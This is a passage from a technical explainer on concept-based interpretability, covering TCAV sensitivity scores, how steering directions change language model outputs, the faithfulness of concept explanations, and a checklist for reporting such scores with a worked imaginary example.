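Some concepts can't be edited in an input, such as a person's income in a brain scan. Rane and colleagues instead selected groups of test cases to check whether a network that predicted age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years, used other traits as clues. For each trait, they drew one group of people in which the trait was unrelated to age and a matched group in which the usual relation remained. For the six traits they could test, the average error differed by at most 0.069 years between the groups,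 and none of the differences was significant. They didn't compute CAVs for this network, but the same test would work for a sensitivity score.

### Edited activations

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied when a step along a concept direction makes a language model more likely to express the concept. They used four models and 50 concepts, and represented each concept at the output by a set of words. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't".

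Let $g$ be the gradient of the total probability of these words and $v$ a direction of length one. Their formula splits the dot-product score into three factors:

$$g\cdot v = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ lists the rates at which the words' logits change along $v$, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the output responds to the step overall. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the concept's probability $q$ can change in this context. It equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$ but about 0.1 at $q = 0.01$. The third, alignment, is positive if the step favours the concept's words over the alternatives.

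Alignment in this sense is not the cosine score. The cosine is $g\cdot v$ as a share of its maximum over all directions $u$ of length one, and responsiveness cancels because it is the same for every direction:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\text{capacity}(v)\times\text{alignment}(v)}{\max_u\,\big[\text{capacity}(u)\times\text{alignment}(u)\big]}$$

Low responsiveness reduced a step's effect by 95% and low capacity reduced it by 84%, while low alignment could reverse it. A reversal changes the sign of both the dot product and the cosine, so either score can show it. Only the dot product reflects low responsiveness, so a direction can have a high cosine score and hardly change the concept's probability.

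The dot product must also use the gradient of the output whose change is being predicted. A log-odds score can stay large when the probability hardly responds, so an analyst predicting the change in probability should multiply that score by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability, or differentiate the probability directly.

Shafran and Geva tested their first factor by taking steps in 64 random directions at 14 strengths. The change predicted from capacity closely matched the measured change in the output distribution. The models responded mainly to a small set of directions, which varied with the context. The effective number of these directions was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than the weights of linear classifiers and 90% more than random directions.

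Restricting the classifiers to high-capacity directions improved their median steering performance by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered their accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%. This is further evidence that a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for changing the output. Switching between the cosine and dot-product scores can't produce this improvement, because it doesn't change the direction.

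### Rebuilding the output

Another test is to delete a concept from the activations and measure how much the prediction worsens. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider such tests unreliable. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind or damage other concepts. Like a long step in Robust CAV, it may also produce an activation unlike any real one, and a network's behaviour on such an activation is a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

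Their alternative is to rebuild the network's outputs from the explanation with a simple weighted sum. At the last layer, the logit for class $k$ is $w_k\cdot a$ plus a constant, which they leave out, and

$$w_k\cdot a = \|w_k\|\left(\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\cdot a\right)$$

A perfect explanation therefore consists of the direction of $w_k$ and its length, which serves as the concept's importance. Since $w_k$ is also the logit's gradient, the test can show what happens when the direction is right but the length is wrong. Kumar and Ahuja did this with a ResNet-50 trained on everyday objects:

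| Explanation | Same top class as the network | Rank correlation of outputs | Distance between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct directions and lengths | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct directions, random lengths | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Random directions and lengths | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The distance runs from 0 to 1. With the correct directions and random lengths, the rebuilt output nearly always had the right top class but was otherwise almost as wrong as a random explanation. Part of the error probably comes from the overall scale, because the logit for the correct class was off by 83% on average. Giving every class the same length, as the cosine does, might work better than random lengths, but the experiment didn't test that. The experiment does show that agreement on the top class is a poor test of whether an explanation has the right sizes.

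The random explanations also served as a check on the evaluation measures. One earlier measure gave a perfect result to the explanation with random lengths because it didn't use the lengths. Under another, a completely random explanation matched the network's top class 97.6% of the time, compared with 9% for the perfect explanation. Any test of a concept score should likewise include random CAVs, which should fail it.

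Kumar and Ahuja used their own measure to compare seven methods that discover concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a distance of 0.195. CRAFT matched the top class 90.6% of the time but had a distance of 0.878. These results don't transfer directly to TCAV, because its users choose the concepts and don't expect them to account for the whole output. Their method also covers only the last layer, where the remaining computation is linear.

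### Reporting a score

A report of concept sensitivity should let a reader separate the effect of the CAV from the effect of the normalisation, and compare the score with something the network actually did. The following steps are enough for most studies:

1. Name the output, the layer and its number of activations.
2. Describe the probe set and the estimator. Give the CAV's accuracy on held-out examples and the average cosine between CAVs from repeated runs. Repeat the score with a probe set from another source.
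3. Report the mean dot-product score and the mean cosine score, each with its standard deviation over inputs.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation of the gradient lengths.
5. Report how often CAVs from shuffled concept labels give scores at least as far from zero as the real ones. If the concept is correlated with the class, shuffle within the class.
6. Make at least one finite intervention, and compare the measured change with the prediction. Edit the input if possible. Otherwise, move the activation by the full difference of means and state that this doesn't test the CAV's meaning.

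Here is how the main numbers might look for an imaginary study that adds stripes to 200 photographs of horses and measures the log-odds of "zebra":

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean dot-product score | 0.40 (standard deviation 0.30) |
| Mean cosine score | 0.09 (standard deviation 0.06) |
| Gradient length | 5.0 (standard deviation 2.0) |
| Shuffled cosine scores at least as far from zero | 3 of 1,000 |
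| Length of the activation's movement after the edit | 6.0 in every photograph |
| Mean change predicted from the CAV | 2.4 |
| Mean change predicted from the actual movement | 1.6 |
| Mean measured change | 1.5 |

The network responds to stripes, and the score has the right sign, but the CAV's prediction is 60% too high. The prediction based on the actual movement is nearly right, so most of the error comes from the CAV's direction, and a better probe set is more likely to help than a different normalisation.
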